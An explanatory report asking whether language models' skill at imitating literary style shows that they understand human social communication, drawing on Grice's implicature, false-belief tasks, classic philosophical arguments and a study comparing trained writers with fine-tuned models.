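# Does Skill at Imitating Language Show That an AI System Understands Human Social Communication?

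## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of a text and then, usually, trained further to follow instructions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. These models are good at style imitation, which means writing new text that readers or statistical measures attribute to a given author or genre. In some blind comparisons, readers have preferred the models' writing to that of trained writers. This report asks whether such skill shows that a system understands people, meaning that it grasps what they believe, want and mean when they talk to one another.

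That conclusion takes two steps. The first is to infer from a system's success on a task that it has the ability the task requires. The second is to infer from that ability that the system can also do the rest of what people do when they communicate. Either step can fail even if the other is sound.

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the gap between performance and ability with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION uses Newton's laws to calculate the distance as d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula leaves out air resistance. But when a time is missing from the table, LOOK-UP has nothing to return, while EQUATION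 can still calculate an answer. LOOK-UP scored higher despite having less ability because it had a shortcut, a way of getting test answers right without the ability the test was meant to measure. A system may also fail a test because of some incidental demand, even though it has the ability in question.

Suppose EQUATION has a real ability to predict well in a vacuum. That doesn't show it can predict well for feathers. This problem matters less in most exams for people. A high score on the bar exam counts in favour of a law graduate because, in people, it plausibly comes with other relevant knowledge and experience. Chen and colleagues point out that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could score in the top 10% on that exam with no experience of legal work. In a publication of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum proposes using language models only as models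 of language use and connecting them to separate models of the thinking that people do before language and independently of it. If he is right to separate the two, a system could use language fluently without being capable of much of that thinking.

### How a language model gets its abilities

Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how a language model usually processes text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. One common scheme splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and successive layers adjust the numbers based on the surrounding text. The list for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the piece of sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Finally, the model assigns a probability to every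 token that could come next.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it reduces the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the training text, where xₜ is the token at position t. This doesn't require labels for what the writers believed or meant.

Developers then train the model further on specially formatted examples so that it follows instructions. They also have people rate its outputs, and train it to produce more of what the raters preferred. So-called reasoning models get additional training to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The human ratings deserve some suspicion here, since a reply that merely sounds perceptive may please a rater as much as one that is perceptive. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that performance on a measure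 becomes poor evidence of understanding once developers optimise a system for that measure.

Two common ways to get a trained model to imitate a particular novelist's style are in-context prompting and fine-tuning. In-context prompting means putting instructions and examples in the model's input, such as a request to write like the three chapters that follow, without changing the model. Fine-tuning means training the model further on a chosen set of texts, perhaps the novelist's complete works, which changes its parameters. If prompting is enough, the trained model could already pick up a style from a sample, though whoever wrote the prompt may deserve part of the credit. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish between the "frozen" trained system, the same system with human instructions added, and the human and model taken as a unit. If fine-tuning is necessary, the new skill may be quite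 narrow, since training on one author's sentences would not obviously help a model notice that a colleague is annoyed.

This does not mean that the abilities are shallow. Keller and Eisenmann argue that a simple training objective can produce complicated internal processing, much as the evolutionary pressure to survive and reproduce led animals to defend territory and form social bonds. Finding out what a given model learned in order to predict text requires examining that model, because knowing how it was trained is not enough.

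### What speakers mean beyond their words

Pragmatics is the study of how speakers mean, and hearers recover, more than the words literally say. Much of the field goes back to *Logic and Conversation* (1975) by the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice proposed that people in a conversation expect each contribution to suit the accepted purpose of the talk at that point. He called this the cooperative principle, and he sorted the more specific expectations, or maxims, under four headings:

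- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity.

People have similar expectations when nobody is talking. A person mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six. A person making a cake does not expect a helper to hand over salt in place of sugar, or a book while they are mixing the ingredients.

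Hearers use the maxims to work out what a speaker has left unsaid. In one of Grice's examples, a man by his car says that he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by does not say that the garage is open, but his reply would be irrelevant if he thought it was shut, so the driver infers that it is open, or at least may be. Grice calls this an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without saying it. The hearer has to infer it, and the speaker can take it back, for example by adding "though it may have closed by now".

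According to Grice, a hearer works out an implicature from the conventional meaning of the words and what they refer to, the cooperative principle and its maxims, the context, and background knowledge. Vocabulary and grammar supply only the first item. The hearer also relies on both parties having all of this available, and on both knowing or assuming that they do. The speaker, in turn, must think that the hearer can work out the implicature. So a competent hearer keeps track of what the speaker knows and what the speaker takes the hearer to know.

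### Beliefs that are false

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to reason from them. The classic test is the false-belief task, in which participants predict what someone with a false belief will think or do. In the standard version, Sally leaves a chocolate in her basket and goes away. While she is gone, Anne moves the chocolate to a box. Participants then say where Sally will look for it when she comes back. Four-year-olds tend to answer correctly that she will look in the basket, while younger children tend to get it wrong.

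Sally's belief has to be false for a reason that Daniel Dennett and other philosophers pointed out in the 1970s. If the chocolate had stayed in the basket, a child could predict where Sally would search from where the chocolate was, without considering her beliefs. Sally's belief and the chocolate's location lead to different predictions only when her belief is false, so only a false belief can show which one the child is using.

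Even so, *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) urged psychologists to stop using it as a test of theory of mind. To pass, a child must also follow a story, remember two locations, and see that the question is where Sally will look, not where she should. Three-year-olds also fail a version that replaces the out-of-date belief with an out-of-date photograph, so their trouble may not be with beliefs. Theory of mind also includes abilities that the task doesn't measure. Two-year-olds are too young for the Sally task, but they adapted to what their parent knew. They were more likely to name a toy on a high shelf and gesture towards it if the parent had been out of the room when it was put there.

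These are complaints about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is named for. Bloom and German still thought that a pass by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be an important finding. It is much less clear that a pass by a language model would be, because the model has very likely been trained on the psychology literature. Keller and Eisenmann report the objection that published versions of such tasks were probably in GPT-4's training data.

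Researchers also separate explicit theory of mind, which is correctly stating what another person believes, wants or feels, from applied theory of mind, which is using that knowledge to predict, judge or respond to behaviour. Some papers call the part that concerns one's own responses "functional". For example, saying "Sally thinks the chocolate is in the basket" is explicit, while telling Sally, unprompted, that Anne has moved it is applied. A system that had only one of these abilities would show a dissociation, which means having one ability without another that people expect to go with it.

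### Three senses of "understanding"

Whether a model understands Sally depends partly on what the word means, and people who argue about it often mean different things.

Some people use "understanding" to mean reliable behaviour in new situations. On this view, a system understands Sally if it answers questions about her correctly across enough unfamiliar stories, whatever goes on inside it. Even a hundred correct answers about the same story would not be enough.

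Others use "understanding" to mean an internal model of how mental states cause behaviour. Such a model would represent that what Sally saw determines what she believes, and that this belief and her wish for chocolate lead her to the basket. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends a general account of this kind, on which understanding requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably connected to what it models and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks current systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise ties grades of understanding to grades of internal organisation, and ranks keeping track of changing facts, such as where the chocolate is now, above merely having a concept of chocolate.

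A third group uses "understanding" to mean conscious experience. Perhaps nobody truly understands a grieving friend without some experience of what grief is like. Chen and colleagues take this view seriously for understanding between people, but note that no account of such experience, or of how to measure it, is widely accepted.

Tests of language models provide evidence about behaviour and internal models, but none of them measures experience. Someone who thinks understanding requires experience can therefore accept every result and still deny, without contradiction, that the machine understands. However, this view gives little help in predicting what the machine will do next.

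Behaviour can also be a poor guide to a system's internal model. If the test stays within LOOK-UP's table and air resistance is negligible, LOOK-UP and EQUATION can give identical answers, so two scientists who agree on every score may still disagree about which program understands falling objects. Chen and colleagues also raise the opposite case, in which a person's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but the person keeps misapplying it. Most of us would hesitate to call that understanding either.

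### One letter, four tasks

In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil, Mr X, who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that Mr X has excellent English and has attended tutorials regularly. This conveys that Mr X is no good at philosophy, and Grice explains how a reader works this out. The teacher is not refusing to cooperate, or he would not have written at all. He knows enough to say more, since Mr X is his pupil, and he knows that the reader wants more. So he must want to convey something he is reluctant to write down, which makes sense only if he thinks Mr X is bad at philosophy.

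Suppose someone asks a language model to rewrite the letter in the style of Dickens. The model needs long, accumulating sentences and comically exact details, which it can learn from the novels. The rewrite may keep or lose the implication that Mr X is a poor candidate, and either can happen without the model having recognised that implication. Grice observed that when an implicature depends on what a speaker says and not on how they say it, saying the same thing another way will keep the implicature. A rewrite that mentions only Mr X's English and attendance therefore stays damning by default. But Dickens's style invites added detail, and a model that adds praise for Mr X's tireless curiosity and brilliance in argument has turned a rejection into a recommendation. Someone judging only the style might give both versions full marks.

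Saying what the teacher means is a problem in pragmatics, but the example is too well known to be a good test. Many texts print the letter and the explanation together, so a model could produce the right answer much as LOOK-UP would. Grice's reasoning suggests a better test, since each premise is a fact that the tester can change. The writer could be someone who taught Mr X only English and knows nothing of his philosophy, or the committee could have already read Mr X's philosophy and asked only about his English and his attendance. In either case, the same letter is no longer an insult. A system that follows the reasoning should give this new answer, while one that has memorised the original answer will probably still report an insult.

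The next question is what the reader will now believe. Usually the reader believes what the writer meant to convey, so a model could answer correctly by repeating its answer about what the writer meant. To test the two separately, suppose that the letter had a second page, full of praise for Mr X's philosophy, which fell out of the envelope. The teacher meant to recommend him, but the committee, with only the first page, will conclude that he is hopeless. As in the Sally task, the model is given information that the person whose belief it must infer lacks. A model might state the committee's belief correctly, which is explicit theory of mind, and still fail to predict that the committee will not interview him, or to suggest telephoning the teacher.

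Writing a version that one reader will decode and another will not is probably the hardest of the four. Suppose Mr X will see the letter before it goes out, and the teacher wants him to be happy with it while the committee gets the message. Grice describes a spoken equivalent, in which one adult talks to another in front of a child, obscurely enough to lose the child but not the adult. The teacher has to find something that the committee knows and Mr X does not, such as that a former pupil, to whom the letter warmly compares him, lasted one term in the department. The whole message then has to depend on that fact. This requires applying theory of mind to two readers at once, and polished prose does not show that the letter worked, because success depends on the two readers coming away with different beliefs.

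The Dickens rewrite doesn't require this tracking of who knows what. Conversely, many people on hiring committees could decode the original at a glance but could not write a paragraph of passable Dickens. A model that learned to continue novels may also have had to learn how letters affect their readers, because novels are full of letters that change what somebody believes. A good pastiche wouldn't establish this, since it can look the same whether or not its author has noticed that Mr X is not getting the job. A tester would have to change the facts around the letter and see whether the model's answers change with them.

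## Arguments for and against inferring understanding from imitation

### Judging by conversation

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

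Turing argued that we cannot directly verify that another person thinks, so anyone who demanded such proof from a machine would have to doubt other people too. In practice, we judge people by what they say and do. The interrogator chooses the typed questions, which can cover almost any area of human life. So if a machine answers them as well as a person would, we have the same grounds for saying that it thinks. Turing accepted that a machine that lost the game might still think, but in a way very unlike a person's.

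The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet prompted by thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied by imagining an oral exam in which a machine is questioned about its sonnet, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would not mind being compared to Christmas. The machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one, not a special one like Christmas.

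That last answer is about what a speaker conveys, which is narrower than the words' literal meaning. Turing says examiners use such questions to find out whether someone has learnt a thing "parrot fashion", and they can't tell that from a finished sonnet. So even the best-known advocate of judging machines by their conversation would probably not have considered a good pastiche enough evidence of understanding.

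The obvious weakness of the game is that the judge can be wrong. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and mark down an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like.

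Block therefore considers a definition that needs no judge, under which a system has conversational intelligence if it is disposed to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks that nobody happens to make. He then argues that even this disposition is not enough for intelligence. He imagines programmers who write down a sensible reply to everything a person could type, then to everything the person could type next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the stored reply, as the LOOK-UP program does, but its table always contains a reply. If its conversation could match an intelligent person's exactly, and if a machine that only looks things up is not intelligent, then intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

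Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine does lack intelligence, but that its linguistic behaviour shows this. He compares the machine to a suitor who recites love poetry that somebody else is whispering to him. A more practical reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a person could choose between only 20 remarks at each of 50 turns, the table would have to cover about 10⁶⁵ conversations, and the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. A long, unpredictable conversation can therefore still be good evidence of intelligence. A short test with familiar questions is weaker evidence, because a table of answers to forty well-known puzzles would fit in a very small file. This practical reply doesn't refute Block, because his claim is about what intelligence is and requires only that the machine be possible.

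### Predicting the people who write

Turing's argument would apply to any machine, however its makers built it. A newer argument depends on how language models learn:

1. Training adjusts a model to give a higher probability to the words that people actually wrote.
2. What people write depends on what they believe, want and intend.
3. Once a model has used up the simpler patterns in text, it can predict better only by picking up on those beliefs, desires and intentions.

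If these premises hold, a good enough predictor of text must model the people who write it.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) goes further, arguing that the difficulty of the task does not stop at human level. A person making up nonsense words can say whatever comes to mind, but a predictor given the first three words, and perhaps trained on everything this person ever posted, must assign as much probability as possible to the fourth. It must also predict the mistakes that people make without trying. Yudkowsky compares a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their errors but need not be error-prone herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if models trained this way ended up thinking as people do. On this view, a model might come to understand people very well without being much like them.

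Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tests a small version of the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author. One type believes one set of statements, another believes a different set, and the third believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author, and trained a small language model on them without author labels. Halfway through a new article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the model's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first type of author, it wrote that type's statements 89% of the time. The model was not trained to identify authors, but it learned to because an author's beliefs help predict the next statement.

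Real authors are harder to model than Andreas's invented ones, who list facts at random. People write to achieve things, and their beliefs do not fit in a list. Andreas claims only that language models sometimes infer partial, approximate versions of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these then influence what the models write. He also describes a failure in which a story's narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but a version of GPT-3 continued the story by saying that she always made it for them when they were a child.

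The argument is weakest on how far training pushes a model towards modelling people. Suppose a 200-token story about Sally contains one token that depends on her false belief, the word for where she looks. A model that considers the basket and the box equally likely gives the right word a probability of 50%, for a loss of −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Tracking her belief perfectly would remove that loss, but this improves the average over the story by less than 0.004 per token. Over trillions of tokens, such gains might still matter. The argument shows that modelling people would improve a model's predictions, but not how much a particular model has improved this way. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected similarly to his claim that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", arguing that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is little guide to how well a given system does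 it. One added that the question has become academic because developers now train models in so many other ways.

Yudkowsky also observes that predicting a particular text generally takes more intelligence than producing a realistic one. A pastiche of Dickens only has to be one of the many things he might have written, whereas predicting his actual next sentence would require knowing much more about him. So someone can accept the whole prediction argument and still think that a successful pastiche adds little evidence of understanding.

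### Symbols without meaning

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denies that any answers, however good, would show that a computer understands. Searle knows no Chinese. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English, which picks out the symbols by their shapes and tells him which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside regard one batch as a story and another as questions about it. The story might concern a man who gets a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Did he eat the hamburger? Searle hands out the Chinese for "no", as a native speaker would, without knowing that the story has a hamburger in it. The argument goes as follows:

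1. A person can follow any computer program by matching shapes, without knowing what the symbols mean.
2. A person who follows a program for Chinese in this way does not understand Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding, this person would understand Chinese.

Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

The best-known reply denies the last premise. The man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and it is the whole system that understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and follow them in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he still would not understand a word. This is less decisive than Searle suggests, because his critics can say that a process in the man's head might understand something that he doesn't. Searle finds this absurd because he thinks the Chinese part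 of the man knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", but his critics dispute that this is all it knows.

Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument gives no reason to expect the room to misread a customer. The argument mainly concerns understanding as something beyond behaviour and internal models. Someone could accept all of it and still be just as worried about whether a chatbot will manipulate them.

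Searle's later, more general version of the argument starts from the premise that programs deal with symbols purely by their form, as course notes in the MIT Open Learning Library explain. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller apply a similar idea to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that has never seen the islands but is very good at finding patterns taps the cable and learns to predict how one of them replies to the other. Later it cuts the cable and replies in that person's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it gets away with vague praise. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, and the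 old messages contain nothing it can adapt.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on words cannot learn meaning, however fluent it becomes, because it has no access to what the words relate to.

One good reply is that what people intend leaves traces in what they write, and Andreas's small model recovered the writers' beliefs from text alone. A language model also reads far more than two islanders' messages, including many texts about bears. And as Keller and Eisenmann note, many of the most powerful models now also process images, audio or video, so "only form" no longer describes them very well. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, when some critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with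 a camera, Searle answered that the camera would merely send him more symbols.

Searle therefore rejects behaviour as evidence of understanding in any computer, whereas Block accepts it as evidence and denies only that it amounts to intelligence. Bender and Koller's general claim is nearly as broad as Searle's, since it covers every system trained only on text. But their octopus story is evidence only against relying on narrow behaviour such as small talk, because the bear was a good test of understanding and the octopus failed it.

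### Playing a part

Some people accept that a model's behaviour is impressive but deny that it reveals the model's own beliefs or intentions. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue this about base models, which have no training beyond predicting text. A base model continues whatever text it is given. If developers begin the text with a description of a helpful assistant, a plausible continuation is what such an assistant would say. On this view, when a chatbot appears to believe or want something, the belief or desire belongs to the character the model is playing.

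They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person playing it picks an object and sticks to it while answering yes-or-no questions. A chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones, then names an object that fits them all. If the player has it generate the last message again, it will sometimes name a different object, which would be unlikely if it had picked one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a hidden note recording the object would easily fix this, and reasoning models can write themselves such notes.

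Role-play is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot is sad when it says so. As the forum essay *LLMs and Literature* observes, nobody has to hold a grudge to write convincingly about one. But role-play is a much weaker reason to doubt that a chatbot has an ability. An actor can play a chess champion in a film without knowing the rules, but to beat real opponents in character he needs some source of good moves. Similarly, a model can't keep playing someone who works out what Mr X's hiring committee believes, in one unfamiliar case after another, unless something is actually working it out. Block notes that it is easy to imagine someone pretending perfectly to be in pain, but hard to see how an unintelligent system could pretend perfectly to be intelligent, though his lookup machine is an attempt to describe one. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once a chatbot's role-play has real effects,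 for instance through email, the distinction between acting for itself and playing a character who does so "starts to look a little moot".

However, if a model's behaviour depends on the role it is playing, it may track a user's beliefs as a tactful counsellor but ignore them as a brisk coding assistant. A tester who sees it succeed in one role can conclude that it is able to track beliefs, but not that it usually does.

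In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024), Kyle Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal competence, which is producing and recognising well-formed language, from functional competence, which is using language to do things in the world. Functional competence also requires reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think. They argue that the two depend on different mechanisms in the human brain. Some people with severe aphasia, for example, can still do arithmetic or reason about other people's beliefs after losing nearly all their language. Predicting text is a good way to learn formal competence, but they found models much less reliable at functional competence, so well-formed prose is poor evidence of social reasoning.

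One reply is that a language model's abilities need not divide along the same lines as a brain's. Models have also improved greatly at some functional tasks. Keller and Eisenmann cite gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, though mathematical skill is weak evidence of tact. The distinction is still useful for sorting tests. Imitating Dickens's long sentences mostly tests formal skill, while deciding what Mr X should not find out tests functional skill. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) argues that evaluations of language models have concentrated on dialogue and largely overlooked how language connects to action, so functional skill has probably been tested too little.

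### What a passed test is worth

Much of this dispute becomes more tractable as a question about evidence. How much more likely is a system to pass a given test if it understands than if it doesn't? Bayes' rule turns the answer into a new probability. Writing U for "the system understands", it states:

P(U | pass) = P(pass | U) × P(U) ÷ [P(pass | U) × P(U) + P(pass | not U) × P(not U)]

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 systems understand human social communication, so a system picked at random has a 30% chance of understanding it. On an easy test, 95% of the systems that understand pass, and so do 80% of those that don't. That gives 285 passes by systems that understand and 560 by systems that don't, so a system that passes has about a 34% chance of understanding, only slightly above the original 30%. On a more discriminating test, the pass rates are 90% and 20%. That gives 270 passes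 with understanding and 140 without, which raises the probability to about 66%.

| Invented test | Pass rate with understanding | Pass rate without | Probability of understanding after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Discriminating | 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |

Passing the easy test is much weaker evidence of understanding than passing the other test, even though systems that understand pass the easy one more often. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the pass rate among systems that understand to the pass rate among those that don't, which is about 1.2 for the easy test and 4.5 for the other. Failing the easy test is quite informative, however, because so few systems that understand would fail it. Writing a convincing pastiche of Dickens is probably more like the easy test, but failing at it may be less informative, because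 many perceptive people can't write like Dickens.

The arguments above affect different parts of this calculation. The prediction argument is a reason to assign a higher probability of understanding before any test. For Searle, the probability that a computer understands merely by running its program starts at zero, and no pass rate can raise it. Block shows that the pass rate without understanding is never zero in principle. Turing's free questioning lowers that rate in practice, and the octopus example shows how high it can be for small talk.

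Reasonable people will also start with different estimates of how likely it is that the system understands, so they can learn from the same result and still disagree. After a pass on the discriminating test, someone who began at 5% should be at about 19%, and someone who began at 60% should be at about 87%.

In practice, a tester doesn't know how often systems with and without understanding would pass, and the rate for systems without it is harder to estimate. The tester can start by running the test on systems that clearly lack the ability, such as a program that matches key words, or by giving a model the questions without the stories. If the model still gets most of them right, it can pass the test without understanding the stories.

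### What makes a test informative

Psychologists would call this a question of construct validity. A test can have construct validity for people but not for language models, because people and models reach both right and wrong answers for different reasons. Keller and Eisenmann describe a classic story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. When a researcher made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person would not know what was inside. That looks like a memorised answer, but other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what transparency implied. Some of the errors may therefore have come from failing to infer that the person could see into the bag, rather than from failing to reason about beliefs.

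The most obvious improvement is to use new items, since the ratio between the pass rates falls towards 1 when models have already read the answers. Changing the names in an old story may not be enough, since a model could still recognise the plot. The tester needs to change a fact that the right answer depends on, as with Mr X's letter. The tester also needs to include cases where the usual answer is still correct, or a model could pass by always giving the unusual one.

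To rule out a shortcut, a tester needs a case where it gives the wrong answer. A model that always answers with an object's original location will pass every standard version of the Sally story but fail if Sally watches Anne move the chocolate. Systems that understand people must still be able to pass the new version. If it depends on an obscure fact about packaging, they will fail it too, and the change will lower both pass rates without improving the ratio between them.

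More tests help only if they do not share a shortcut. Passing five independent versions of the invented easy test would raise the probability from 30% to about 50%, and passing two independent versions of the discriminating test would raise it to about 90%. But if the same trick solves all five easy tests, so that any system that passes one passes the rest, the last four passes add no evidence and the probability stays at 34%, where the first pass left it. This is a reason to require success across different tasks, such as explaining what a letter implies, predicting what its reader will do, and deciding whether to telephone the writer, because a single trick is less likely to work for all of them.

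A result also covers only the systems and languages tested. Gvoždiak (2026), in *Pragmatics beyond Humans*, criticises researchers for treating particular models as AI in general and particular languages as language in general. And the calculation treats understanding as all or nothing, which Keller and Eisenmann reject because people have it to different degrees. A tester can avoid this problem by replacing "understands" with something more specific, such as "tracks who knows what in unfamiliar English conversations about as well as a typical adult", though a sonnet would be a poor test of that ability.

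## Experiments on imitating literary and personal style

*Can We Fall in Love with AI Fiction?* (Elkins, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which readers who were not poetry experts were more likely to think a poem was written by a human if it was by GPT-3.5 than if it was by a canonical poet. They also rated GPT-3.5's poems more highly for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. The same model often got the transparent bag of popcorn wrong, so a model can write pleasing verse before it reasons reliably about what someone can see. But non-experts may miss faults that a poet would notice, and a later experiment used stricter judges.

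### Trained writers against language models

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. The writers wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Virginia Woolf. They were paid $75 per excerpt and had no time limit. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis, putting them on record in advance, which makes it harder to report only the comparisons that came out well.

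Each writer received twenty excerpts from across the author's work, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage. That account came from a real passage by the author. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a companion paper (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), gives an example from Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*. The imitator learns what happens in one passage and has to write it as Moshfegh might. In the in-context prompting condition, the language models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers.

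For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o described what happens in each passage. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose. They excluded the test passages from the training data.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited online then judged the excerpts. No writer judged their own work, and none of the judges knew which excerpts were AI-generated. To assess quality, judges read one human and one AI excerpt and chose the better written. To assess stylistic fidelity, they also read the author's original passage and chose the excerpt that better captured its style and voice.

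Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. When trained readers judged the style of the fine-tuned models, they chose the AI excerpt about 74% of the time, so its odds were 74 ÷ 26, or about 2.85. The odds for the human excerpt were 26 ÷ 74, or about 0.35. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second, which is about 8.1, or 8.16 without the rounding. A ratio of 1 would mean that readers had no preference, and a ratio below 1 would mean that they preferred the human excerpt. Readers chose the AI excerpt slightly less than three times as often as the human one, not eight times as often, as the ratio might suggest.

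| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted | Share choosing AI | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | Share choosing AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The paper gives the shares for the fine-tuned models, and those for the prompted models follow from the odds ratios by the same arithmetic.

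Fine-tuning therefore reversed the trained readers' preference on both questions, though only narrowly on quality, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.16 to 3.02. The general readers liked the AI's writing even before fine-tuning, but the trained readers' reversal is the more interesting result because the general readers barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the general readers scored about 0.1 on the prompted excerpts, while the trained readers scored 0.58 on style and 0.41 on quality.

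Fine-tuning also removed most of the signs that a machine had written the text. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. Among the prompted excerpts, trained readers tended to dislike those that Pangram scored as more machine-like, and the density of clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, cliché density accounted for about 1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

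The researchers checked whether the fine-tuned models had memorised the novels and found no verbatim copying from the training data. On a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, the excerpts scored 0.16 to 0.23 against the originals. These results suggest that the models did not copy these 30 excerpts, but *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which fine-tuning on literary text led models to reproduce passages they had memorised.

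The comparison was not quite even, because the fine-tuned models had trained on an author's complete works, while the writers had twenty excerpts and whatever they remembered from their own reading. For each author, readers also compared only one fine-tuned excerpt with three human ones. The models are now several generations old, so the trained readers' low opinion of prompted excerpts may not apply to current models. The fine-tuning result should remain more relevant, because newer models are unlikely to be worse at this than GPT-4o was.

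### Style without deciding what happens

The instructions described what happens in each passage, so most of the questions about people were settled before anyone began to write. Suppose a woman in one passage realises that her sister is lying about the money, and pretends not to notice. Whoever wrote the original had to work out what each sister knows and wants, and why the woman would keep quiet. The imitator gets all of this from the description and has to write the prose. Rewriting Mr X's reference in the style of Dickens is similar, because the teacher has already decided what the committee should conclude.

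It is also hard to see why the fine-tuning would have made GPT-4o much more perceptive about people. It taught each copy to turn a description into one author's sentences, and that was enough to take it from losing to winning. If its social understanding stayed roughly where it was, then judgements of its style moved a long way without it. But nobody measured that understanding before and after, and an author's complete works contain plenty about how people behave. (Fine-tuning can also change what a test score means, which matters when comparing abilities across models.)

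On style, 29 of the 30 fine-tuned models beat the human writers more often than not, and the amount of the author's writing they had trained on made no apparent difference to their success. Judging by the cost of the training, that amount ranged from a little under one million tokens to about eleven million. If imitating Moshfegh well required gradually learning how Moshfegh sees people, one might expect extra novels to help. But this is weak evidence, because even the smallest collection was an author's complete works, which may already have been enough to learn both how the author writes and how the author sees people.

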